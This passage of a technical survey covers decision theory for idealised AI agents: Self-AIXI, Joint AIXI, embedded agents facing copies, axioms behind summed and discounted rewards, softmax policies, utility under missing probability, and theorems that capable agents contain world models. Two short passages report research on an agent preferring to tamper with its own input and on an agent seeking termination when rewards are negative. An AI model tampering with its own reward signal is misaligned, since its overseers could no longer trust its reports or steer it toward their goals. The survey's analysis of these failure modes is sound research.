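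Another assumption is that the self-model doesn't underrate the agent's future much more after an action the agent doesn't take than after those it does. The example violates this, since the self-model underrates the future by 0.75 if the agent starts the task and not at all if it takes the safe reward. If nobody ever starts the task for the agent, and its successes elsewhere don't make it more confident about this task, it takes the safe reward of 0.3 forever.

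Catt and colleagues expected the assumption to hold for all reasonable classes, apart from a few exotic ones. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for the universal prior by constructing a reference machine and a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though Self-AIXI has a grain of truth. Planning two or ten steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general. In the example, an agent that plans one more action itself assigns starting the task a value of 0.5, so it starts, but it would again assign a value of only 0.25 to a task that needs three correct actions. The agent does converge if its planning horizon grows without limit.

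### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas Joint AIXI predicts actions and percepts together with one universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that the joint design fails.

The danger is that a program can gain credit for predicting the agent's actions and then mislead it about percepts. Suppose, in a simplified example, that each percept copies the latest action and the agent always takes action 1. It considers two hypotheses, with equal weight at the start:

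| Hypothesis | Probability of action 1 | Probability of percept 1 after action 1 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions, percept copies the action | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Action always 1, random percepts | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both hypotheses predict the history equally well, so their weights are equal again after every step. Each new action then shifts the weights to 1/3 for the copying hypothesis and 2/3 for the other, so the agent gives the correct percept a probability of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, however often it has seen the pattern. Ordinary AIXI weights hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts, so after ten steps it would favour the copying hypothesis by 1,024 to 1.

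The universal prior also contains a program that predicts both parts correctly, and in this example it soon outweighs the others. Such a program exists whenever the actions are computable, so Wyeth and Hutter's proof of failure requires uncomputable actions. For some uncomputable action sequences, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero, while AIXI's mixture always assigns that run at least the prior weight of the copying environment. Joint AIXI's model therefore does not dominate AIXI's mixture, and AIXI's guarantee for learning environments does not extend to joint AIXI.

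Joint AIXI's own choices, like AIXI's, are harder to compute than anything in its class, so the agent lacks a grain of truth about itself. Wyeth and Hutter therefore had to allow for arbitrary actions. They also mention another mixture, which uses only each program's predictions of percepts given the actions and updates the weights on percepts alone. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. In the example, it would settle on the copying hypothesis, just as AIXI does.

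### Embedded agents and their copies

Meulemans and colleagues also predict actions and percepts together, but their class of hypotheses includes the agent. They call a hypothesis about the whole history a universe. Each universe contains a policy for the agent and an environment, which may contain other agents. The agent updates its beliefs about universes on both its own actions and its percepts. It uses the action-evidential rule, which treats each possible action as evidence about which universe the agent is in. It can plan to the horizon or, like Self-AIXI, only a few steps ahead.

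With a reflective oracle, such agents can include universes containing agents like themselves in the class they consider. They can then predict their own actions, and their predictions of themselves and each other converge along the path they take.

Meulemans and colleagues also construct a second kind of oracle, which answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture over programs that use this oracle. It is closer to Solomonoff's theory because it doesn't turn the missing probability of programs that never answer into zeros and ones. But all agents must share one prior and can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so they can only approximate the best plan. The approximation can become arbitrarily close over time.

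What distinguishes these agents is that their beliefs about their own policy and about the environment can depend on each other. The degree of similarity between a policy π and an environment ν, according to a prior w, is

log₂ [w(π and ν together) / (w(π) · w(ν))].

Suppose there are only two possible policies, each with probability 1/2, and the environment is another player whose policy is a copy of the agent's with probability 1/2 and otherwise drawn independently. Each matching pair of policies has probability 0.375, compared with 0.25 under independence, so its similarity is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. Each pair that doesn't match has probability 0.125 and a similarity of −1 bit. If every pair had similarity 0, the agent would behave exactly like one that keeps the two beliefs separate.

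Under the universal prior, the similarity between a policy and an environment has no upper limit for any reference machine, because the two can share a long piece of code. If each takes 1,000 bits to describe, but both together take only 1,010, their similarity is roughly 990 bits. On average over the prior, an agent that accounts for similarity predicts at least as well as one that ignores it, though it may do worse in a universe whose agents are unusually different.

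The consequences for behaviour appear in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Both players choose at the same time, and the agent receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so an agent defects if it considers the other's choice independent of its own. An agent that is sure it faces an exact copy of itself cooperates, because it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

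Usually the agent isn't sure. Let α be the probability that the other player is a copy, and c the probability that a player who isn't a copy cooperates. Then

value of cooperating = 2α + 2(1 − α)c,

value of defecting = 1 + 2(1 − α)c.

The difference is 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates if α is above 1/2, whatever c is.

In a repeated game, the agents can find out that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Because they follow the same policy, they always make the same choice, and this is evidence for the copy hypothesis. A pair of copies defects together if a single policy drawn from the prior defects, whereas with unrelated players two separately drawn policies must both defect. Suppose α starts at 0.2, with invented probabilities for how long a policy keeps defecting against a defector:

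| Round | Probability that a policy has defected in all earlier rounds | Belief in a copy | Gain from cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | +0.11 |

Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards. If at least a quarter of the prior weight belonged to policies that defect forever against a defector, each agent's belief that the other is a copy of it would never exceed 1/2, and both agents would always defect.

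Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on the starting value of α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Ockham's razor favours a high value, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares just two universes, while α depends on the total weight of each kind, and there are many more ways to have two different agents than two identical ones. These totals depend on the reference machine, so the universal prior alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. "Always defect" is also a very short program, which raises the threshold that α has to pass.

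AIXI and the embedded agent differ less than the one-round game suggests. AIXI would defect if its class contained only environments that follow the rules of the game, under which neither player's choice can influence the other's. But its class contains every computable environment, including one in which the other player copies AIXI's move. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that gives this environment a prior weight of α starts to cooperate under the same condition as the embedded agent. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's. The embedded agent can cooperate without a false belief about causes, and it has a better reason to give the relevant hypothesis a high prior weight. Whether the embedded agent's choice is rational is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, since a causal theorist would say that each agent gives up 1 unit of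 payoff by cooperating.

Treating its own actions as evidence can also make it harder for an agent to explore. An embedded agent can believe that deviating from its policy would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe, even if it doesn't expect the deviation to cause a disaster, and it will not test that belief.

All these agents depend on a shared oracle that fixes a consistent set of mutual predictions before anyone acts. Meulemans and colleagues consider this a serious limitation and expect any practical approximation to lack a grain of truth. Nobody knows how quickly the benefits would fade as a result. The agents are also only partly embedded. They treat themselves as part of the universe, but the theory assumes that they carry out their policy and that nothing in the universe can damage or rewrite it. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model without this protection,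 in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that much can be learned about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

### What remains of the 2011 axioms

The 2011 axioms describe an outside observer who bets on events. None of these papers compares its agents with these axioms, so the comparison below, including its examples, does not come from any source.

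Reflective AIXI satisfies the axioms because it has a single mixture over environments, its actions give it no evidence about which environment it is in, and it maximises expected reward. It differs from AIXI only in its class of hypotheses.

An embedded agent that plans to the horizon also satisfies Sunehag and Hutter's rationality axioms, as long as every bet is tied to an action, as in their theory for active agents. The agent has one distribution over percepts for each action and compares the actions' expected rewards. It has no reason to abandon its plan later, because it plans as if its predictions of percepts, given the history and the latest action, described one fixed environment.

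However, this representation is misleading. An agent certain that it faces a copy of itself expects the other player to cooperate with probability 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. The only joint distribution with these marginals assigns probability 1 to "the other player would do whatever I did". Read as a causal claim, this is the false belief of the AIXI that cooperates. The axioms don't distinguish evidence from causes, so they can't be used to distinguish the two agents.

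The adding axiom fails once bets on the other player are offered separately from the actions. Suppose bet X pays 3 if the other player defects and costs 4 if the other player cooperates, and bet Y does the reverse. The agent is sure that its copy receives the same offers and makes the same choices:

| Bets accepted | Total if the agent cooperates | Total if it defects | Best total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
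| None | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| X | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | −3 | 5 |
| X and Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent would accept X alone or Y alone, but accepting both guarantees a loss of 1. Its position is like that of the manager who can bet on a promotion she decides herself, except that the agent has no influence on the event. An agent that assigns probability 1/2 to the other player's cooperation, whatever it does itself, would refuse both bets and satisfy the axiom.

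For the same reason, bets can't measure what the embedded agent believes about the other player before it has chosen an action. Without a bet, it would be certain that the other player will cooperate. Anyone who tests this by offering X makes the agent defect, and therefore expect defection. Bets also can't measure the probabilities that Self-AIXI's self-model gives to the agent's next action. These probabilities are useful for planning, but the agent would not buy and sell bets at the prices they imply, since it could win either side by choosing its action accordingly. Ramsey and de Finetti's proposed link between belief and betting does not extend to these probabilities.

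Self-AIXI violates a different axiom if we judge it by its choice between whole policies. In the example task, one policy earns 1 for certain and another earns 0.3 for certain. By taking the safe reward, the agent in effect chooses the second policy, which is equivalent to accepting a bet that loses 0.7 in every outcome. Each single action is still consistent, given what the agent expects of itself. The loss arises because the agent predicts its own later choices when it could decide them.

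Finally, an embedded agent's beliefs affect what it is trying to predict. AIXI's true environment does not depend on its prior. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an embedded agent's true universe includes its own policy, which depends on its prior and on how it plans. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, raising both agents' α from 0.2 to 0.6 would make them cooperate from the first round, which would change the history each is trying to predict.

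## What justifies adding up rewards, since 2019

The 2011 axioms take the reward at each step as given and assume that the agent cares about the total. Richard Sutton conjectured that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this "reward hypothesis" to hold.

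One version of the hypothesis is trivially true. If an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the resulting change in utility. If a history has a utility of 3 after one step and 5 after two, the rewards are 3 and 2. But computing such a reward may require remembering everything that happened before. It is harder to establish when the reward can depend on the latest step alone.

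### A discount for every action

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the usual fixed discount factor fails. A walker follows a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. The walker's utilities are:

| Plan | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
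| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump at once | 80 |
| Start in the middle, jump after one step | 70 |
| Start high, jump twice at once | 70 |
| Start high, jump twice after one step | 60 |

Adding a step along the middle path before a plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70, so the step's reward must be 70 − 80γ. Likewise, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever would be better than staying on the high path forever, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9, these plans would be worth −20 and −30, but they should be worth 0 and 50.

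Pitis asks what rationality requires of such preferences. The objects of preference are pairs of a starting state and a policy. Four of Pitis's seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the others are:

1. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
2. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two continuations the same way before taking an action as it does just after, while the result is still unknown.
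3. Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

The axioms imply that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state. By dynamic consistency, the utility of "a, then Π" and the expected utility of Π after a rank all continuations alike. The two scales can therefore differ only in their zero and unit, so a positive factor and a constant convert one into the other. The constant is the reward and the factor is the discount, and both may vary with the state and action. On the cliff, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for each step on the high path, with discounts of 0.875 or 0.9 elsewhere, reproduce the whole table.

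The discount for an action may exceed 1. Suppose each step on the high path has a discount of 1.2, but half the time the walker slips to the middle, where the best plan is worth 80. The value U of trying to stay high then satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The value is finite because the discount times the chance of staying high is 0.6, which is less than 1.

Horizon continuity rules out some goals that people have. For example, someone may want a flame to burn forever and place no value on tending it for a million years and then letting it go out.

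A fixed discount can still produce optimal behaviour. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the right value to taking any action and then following the best policy. Only worse plans get the wrong values, as with the high and middle paths. These errors are harmless if the agent finds the best plan, but a weaker agent may prefer the worse of two mediocre plans.

### When the past may be ignored

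Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach the same formula with a single axiom beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They call it memorylessness: if two lotteries over futures start from the same state, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on how it got there. Each step t then has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on the utility of whatever follows:

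u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ).

For example, suppose a robot carries a full bucket along two corridors and wants to deliver as much water as possible. It has a choice of two routes in each corridor, and every route spills some of the water:

| | Route C keeps 0.8 | Route D keeps 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route A keeps 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Route B keeps 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The multiplier for each route is the share of water it keeps. C is better than D after either A or B, so the robot's preferences are memoryless. But a plain sum of rewards can't express the goal, because C's advantage is 0.36 after A and only 0.20 after B. An even chance of AC or BD delivers 0.46 on average, while an even chance of AD or BC delivers 0.38. A plain sum would value these lotteries equally, because each route has a probability of 1/2 in both.

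Plain sums require a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose two lotteries each contain a part with the same probability and the same beginning. Replacing that beginning with another in both lotteries must not change which lottery is preferred, even if their other parts differ. Under this axiom, all multipliers are 1. The bucket example breaks the axiom only because the state leaves out the water level. If the state includes the level, the reward for each step can be the change in level, and the rewards add up.

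If the state includes the water level, the goal satisfies an even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, under which only the first and last states matter. The utility of a history is then φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ, which here is the water level. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples. Gymnastics violates the axiom because the judges score the whole performance.

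### The exact condition

Bowling and colleagues replace these axioms with one that has the discount built in. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for every step t and all lotteries A and B over histories, the agent is indifferent between

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B, and
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

Putting t in front of two prospects multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). Route B has a multiplier of 0.5, so it halves C's advantage over D from 0.4 to 0.2. The robot is therefore indifferent between a 2/3 chance of BC with a 1/3 chance of D alone, and a 2/3 chance of BD with a 1/3 chance of C alone, since both gambles have an expected utility of 0.4.

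If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the axiom gives u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A). Utility is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, and the reward for each step is the utility of that step alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form, with every γ(t) between 0 and 1, if and only if they satisfy the new axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

With γ(t) = 1 for every step, the axiom is equivalent to additivity. With γ(t) = 0, nothing after t matters, as at the end of a game. Bowling and colleagues state that if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. But this equivalence fails at zero, because memorylessness would require an agent that is indifferent between all futures after t to be indifferent between them without t as well.

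These preferences concern finite histories, but policies may run forever, so Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this view natural but only one of several possible. This rule can leave policies unranked. Without discounting, rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … give totals of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so the lead changes at every step.

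### Goals that break the axioms

A robot has two hours to clean the hall and the kitchen, one room per hour, in either order. Its preferences violate both memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference, because in the second hour it prefers whichever room it hasn't cleaned yet. Recording in the state which room is clean solves this problem.

More memory doesn't help with goals that break von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms. Suppose a taxi must be on time at least half the time and, within that limit, earn as much as possible. A slow route earns 1 and is always on time, while a detour earns 3 and is always late. The slow route is better because the detour breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi flips a fair coin to decide between taking its route and staying parked, which earns 0 and counts as on time. With the coin flip, the detour meets the limit and earns 1.5 on average, while the slow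 route earns 0.5. The detour is now better, and this reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a more abstract example.

They also discuss an agent that dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the agent subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the first reward to the state. Adding it can produce the right behaviour here, but the goal also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, the agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1, but prefers an even chance of 1 or 0 to an even chance of 2 or 0.

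A goal can also violate continuity. If a taxi should put avoiding accidents strictly ahead of earning money, no amount of money justifies even a tiny increase in the chance of an accident. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity, keeps a form of memorylessness, and derives rewards that are lists of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at later ones only to break ties. The discount for each step becomes a matrix, or zero.

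### Discounts that keep an agent to its plan

The discount can also change as the agent gets older. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the agent use a new list of weights for future rewards at every step. They prove that the agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if, at each step, its weights for the remaining rewards are proportional to its original weights for them. If the ratio between the weights for two future steps ever changed, an environment could include a choice between rewards at those steps, sized so that the agent would first prefer one and later the other.

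| Discounting | Weight, at step k, of the reward at step t | Time consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to a fixed last step, then 0 | Yes |
| Geometric | γᵗ | Yes |
| Power | 1/t² | Yes |
| Sliding horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay t − k, only geometric discounting is consistent. One step later, the rewards that had the second and third weights have the first and second. The ratio of their weights stays the same only if each weight is the same multiple of the one before.

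Hyperbolic discounting fits a common human habit. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. With κ = 1, the $110 is worth 3.4 and the $100 is worth 3.2 at first, but on the thirtieth day they are worth 55 and 100. This reversal also violates Pitis's dynamic consistency.

A sliding horizon can make an agent postpone a reward forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, so it never collects the prize. With γ = 0.9 and no horizon, the agent collects at step 3, where the discounted prize is largest.

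Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistency by how much the weights change between steps, so small inconsistencies, such as those from rounding errors or from cutting off a geometric discount far in the future, cause little loss. An agent that knows it is inconsistent can also treat its later selves as other players in a game. In the prize example, this game has two equilibria, one in which the agent collects at odd steps and one in which it collects at even steps. The first self does best by waiting for the second to collect 2/3.

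Unlike geometric discounting, power discounting also makes an agent look further ahead as it ages, which Hutter's 2002 theorem about learning requires. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends it for this combination. With weights of 1/t², about half of the remaining weight at step k is on the next k steps, so an agent of age 1,000 looks about 1,000 steps ahead. But some theorems need a bounded horizon. The results in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extend to time-consistent discounts that shrink faster than a geometric sequence, and 1/t² shrinks more slowly than that.

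### Randomised policies: chance and choice

Many reinforcement learning systems choose at random, with better actions more likely. The usual rule, called softmax, takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value and β determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. Such systems often also receive a bonus of 1/β times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The value of a state is then

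V = Σ π(a) · Q(a) + entropy/β = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q(a)).

This conflicts with the independence axiom, under which a random choice is worth exactly the average of its possible results. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance outside the agent. Lotteries are over plans that involve no randomness of the agent's own, and other axioms govern the agent's choices:

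1. Irrelevant alternatives, for the policy: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
2. Irrelevant alternatives, for values: an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
3. Monotonicity: better actions are more probable, and improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

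Pitis proves that these axioms, dynamic consistency, and the restricted expected-utility axioms lead to the softmax rule and the entropy bonus if there are at least three actions, discounts are below 1, and the agent averages the values of its later choices over the environment's randomness. The exponential appears because only an exponential function turns sums of value differences into products of probability ratios. For example, if a is twice as probable as b and b is three times as probable as c, then a is six times as probable as c, and the value difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences.

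In a two-step example, the first step gives no reward and leads either to a room with one action worth 1.5 or to a room with three actions worth 1 each. With β = 1 and no discounting, the second room is worth 1 + ln 3, or about 2.10, so the agent enters it with probability 0.65. If chance picked one of the three actions instead, the second room would be worth 1. The agent accepts a lower reward to be able to choose, but the bonus for having a choice shrinks as β grows, and above about 2.2 the first room is worth more.

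The bonus is hard to defend when the options are near-copies. The agent would value the second room just as highly if it contained three identical buttons. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, and gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. Grouping similar options before applying the rule reduces this distortion.

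Thompson sampling breaks the first of these axioms. Suppose action *a* is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and *b* is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The agent picks *a* three times as often as *b*, but only twice as often once a third action worth exactly 3 is available. The proof relies mostly on the axiom on values. Pitis acknowledges that this axiom is a strong assumption and that the theory doesn't explain why choice is valuable. The axioms also don't determine β, since multiplying all rewards by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves the policy unchanged.

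### AIXI with other utilities

Another response to the limits of summed reward is to give the agent a utility for each whole history. For AIXI, this idea dates back at least to 2012, when Alex Mennen discussed it in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out the mathematics in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent keeps AIXI's universal prior and can maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility to within any given margin. Discounted rewards have this property, but a utility function that only values a flame burning forever doesn't, because the flame could still go out after any finite beginning.

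Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Without it, an agent may face a prize of 1 − 1/t that it can collect once, at any step t, with no discounting. Waiting one more step always increases the prize, but never collecting it yields nothing, so no policy is best. Continuity also keeps utilities bounded when each step has finitely many possible actions and percepts. This matters because de Blanc (2009) found in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that, under certain assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined if utility is unbounded.

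A utility function over histories can't refer to anything the agent never perceives. An agent that cares about what it sees may therefore still prefer to tamper with its own input, which was one of Mennen's concerns about AIXI.

### Missing probability as death or ignorance

AIXI's prior is a semimeasure, so some probability belongs to programs that stop producing percepts. An expected utility needs a rule for this missing part. Suppose histories with utility 1 have probability 0.5, histories with utility 0.2 have probability 0.3, and 0.2 is missing:

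| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Death, with utility 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst listed utility | 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 |
| Rescaling the rest to sum to 1 | 0.56/0.8 = 0.70 |
| Ignorance, assuming the best listed utility | 0.56 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76 |

On the first reading, the history ends, and the agent needs a utility for every finite history. On the second, the history continues, but the agent's hypotheses fail to predict what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, which divide the missing probability among the possible continuations in every possible way. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution, the opposite of the optimist's rule. The Choquet integral gives this worst-case value.

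The two readings give the same value for the usual kind of AIXI. If rewards are never negative, come from a finite set and can be 0, the worst possible continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value then equals the standard recursive value.

Interpreting missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices if 0 is not a possible reward. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, each missing reward is at least 1, and counting it as 1 makes always taking action 2 worth 4/3. The agent therefore prefers always taking action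 2 only under the ignorance interpretation.

Reading missing probability as death is stranger when rewards are negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent that knows its environment seeks death if its rewards range from −1 to 0, because death counts as 0. Under the worst-case reading, missing probability counts as a reward of −1 forever, so the agent has no such reason to seek that outcome.

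The worst-case value is also easier to compute. If the utility function is continuous and a program can approximate both it and the probabilities of histories from below, then a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below. This works because longer computation can only move missing probability to histories that are at least as good as the worst. In the table, if half of the missing 0.2 turns out to belong to histories with utility 1, the value rises from 0.60 to 0.68. If death is valued at 0 and rewards are negative, moving missing probability to other histories can lower the value, and this kind of approximation generally fails.

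This result does not directly improve on Leike's finding that a nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable, a finding that needs only a weaker property of the value. Wyeth and Hutter also do not regard the result as an argument for pessimism. They know of no strong reason to equate missing probability with death, and they say ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

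## Whether a capable agent must have a model of its environment, since 2025

The 2011 theorem derives probabilities from consistent opinions on every bet, but it does not guarantee that those probabilities are accurate. A cleaning robot can satisfy all four axioms and still expect its battery to last, even if the battery has run flat every previous afternoon. Newer theorems instead assume that an agent succeeds at many tasks, and show that its behaviour contains accurate information about how its environment works.

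In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently just by reacting to it. Many successful learning systems are similarly "model-free". They learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what those actions do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that even such a system must acquire a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

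### Reading probabilities off choices

In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action in a given state leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes traps such as Hutter's hell.

The agent receives a goal instead of rewards. A goal is either one sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. Each sub-goal is due now, at the next step or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

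The only assumptions about the agent are that its policy doesn't randomise and that it is competent. Competent means that, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, if the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.5, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.4.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example of how an agent's choice can reveal something about its environment. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five positions. Steps to the left succeed with one probability and steps to the right with another, and a failed step leaves the agent where it is. From either end, a further step outwards leads back to the middle. The goal is to reach an end and return to the middle on the next step. The agent can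 be sure of reaching either end, so only the last step is risky, and a good agent picks the end where that step is more likely to succeed.

This reveals which of two probabilities is larger, but not how large either is. To estimate the probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′, Richens and colleagues offer a goal with two branches. If the agent's first action is a, it must then try the transition n times and succeed at most k times. If its first action is some other action b, it must succeed more than k times. The agent can always return to s for another try and can't influence how a try turns out, so its chances follow the binomial distribution. For p = 0.3 and n = 10 they are:

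| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action | First action allowed if δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b | b |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | b | a or b |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | a | a or b |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a | a |

The estimate of p is k/n, where k is the smallest value at which the agent starts with a. An optimal agent switches at k = 3, which gives 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4. Varying k is like adjusting the price of Ramsey's rain ticket until the buyer becomes a seller.

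In general, the estimate is off by at most

√(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.065 with 100 tries and 0.0065 with 10,000. (The published bound is in terms of goal depth, which is 2n + 1 for n tries.) The bound falls to zero as the number of tries grows, for every δ below 1, so even an agent that usually fails at very long goals must have accurate information about the transition. This is because the share of successes in a long series is almost certain to be close to p, and an agent that acted on a wrong value of p would sometimes choose a branch with practically no chance of success.

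Rare events are an exception. If p = 0.001, "no successes" is the more likely branch until the number of tries reaches 693. Up to that point, an agent that treats the event as impossible makes the same choices as one that knows its true probability, which matters if the event is an accident.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to pick a branch and then does its best succeeds with probability exactly 1/2, whatever p is. The best possible chance is never above 1, so this agent always achieves at least half of it, and its choices contain no information about p. Below the limit, the estimate still converges, but the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For p = 0.3, δ = 0.4 and 100 tries, the error is at most about 0.11, compared with 0.06.

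### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure, in which the agent chooses between, for example, ten successes in a row and k failures in a row. If the probability of success, p, is 0.8, ten successes have a probability of 0.107, one failure has 0.2 and two failures have 0.04, so a good agent switches from failures to successes at k = 2. Solving p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^1.5, where 1.5 is halfway between one failure and two, gives an estimate of 0.79 for p.

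The environment was random, with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible results for each action in each state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The mean error of the recovered probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of training, was:

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
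| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked, because the agents did well on average. Most of the error that remained at great depth probably came from the agents themselves. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

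However, these agents were model-based. Each learned transition probabilities and planned with them, so the experiment recovered models that the researchers had built in. It did not test whether a model-free system acquires a model.

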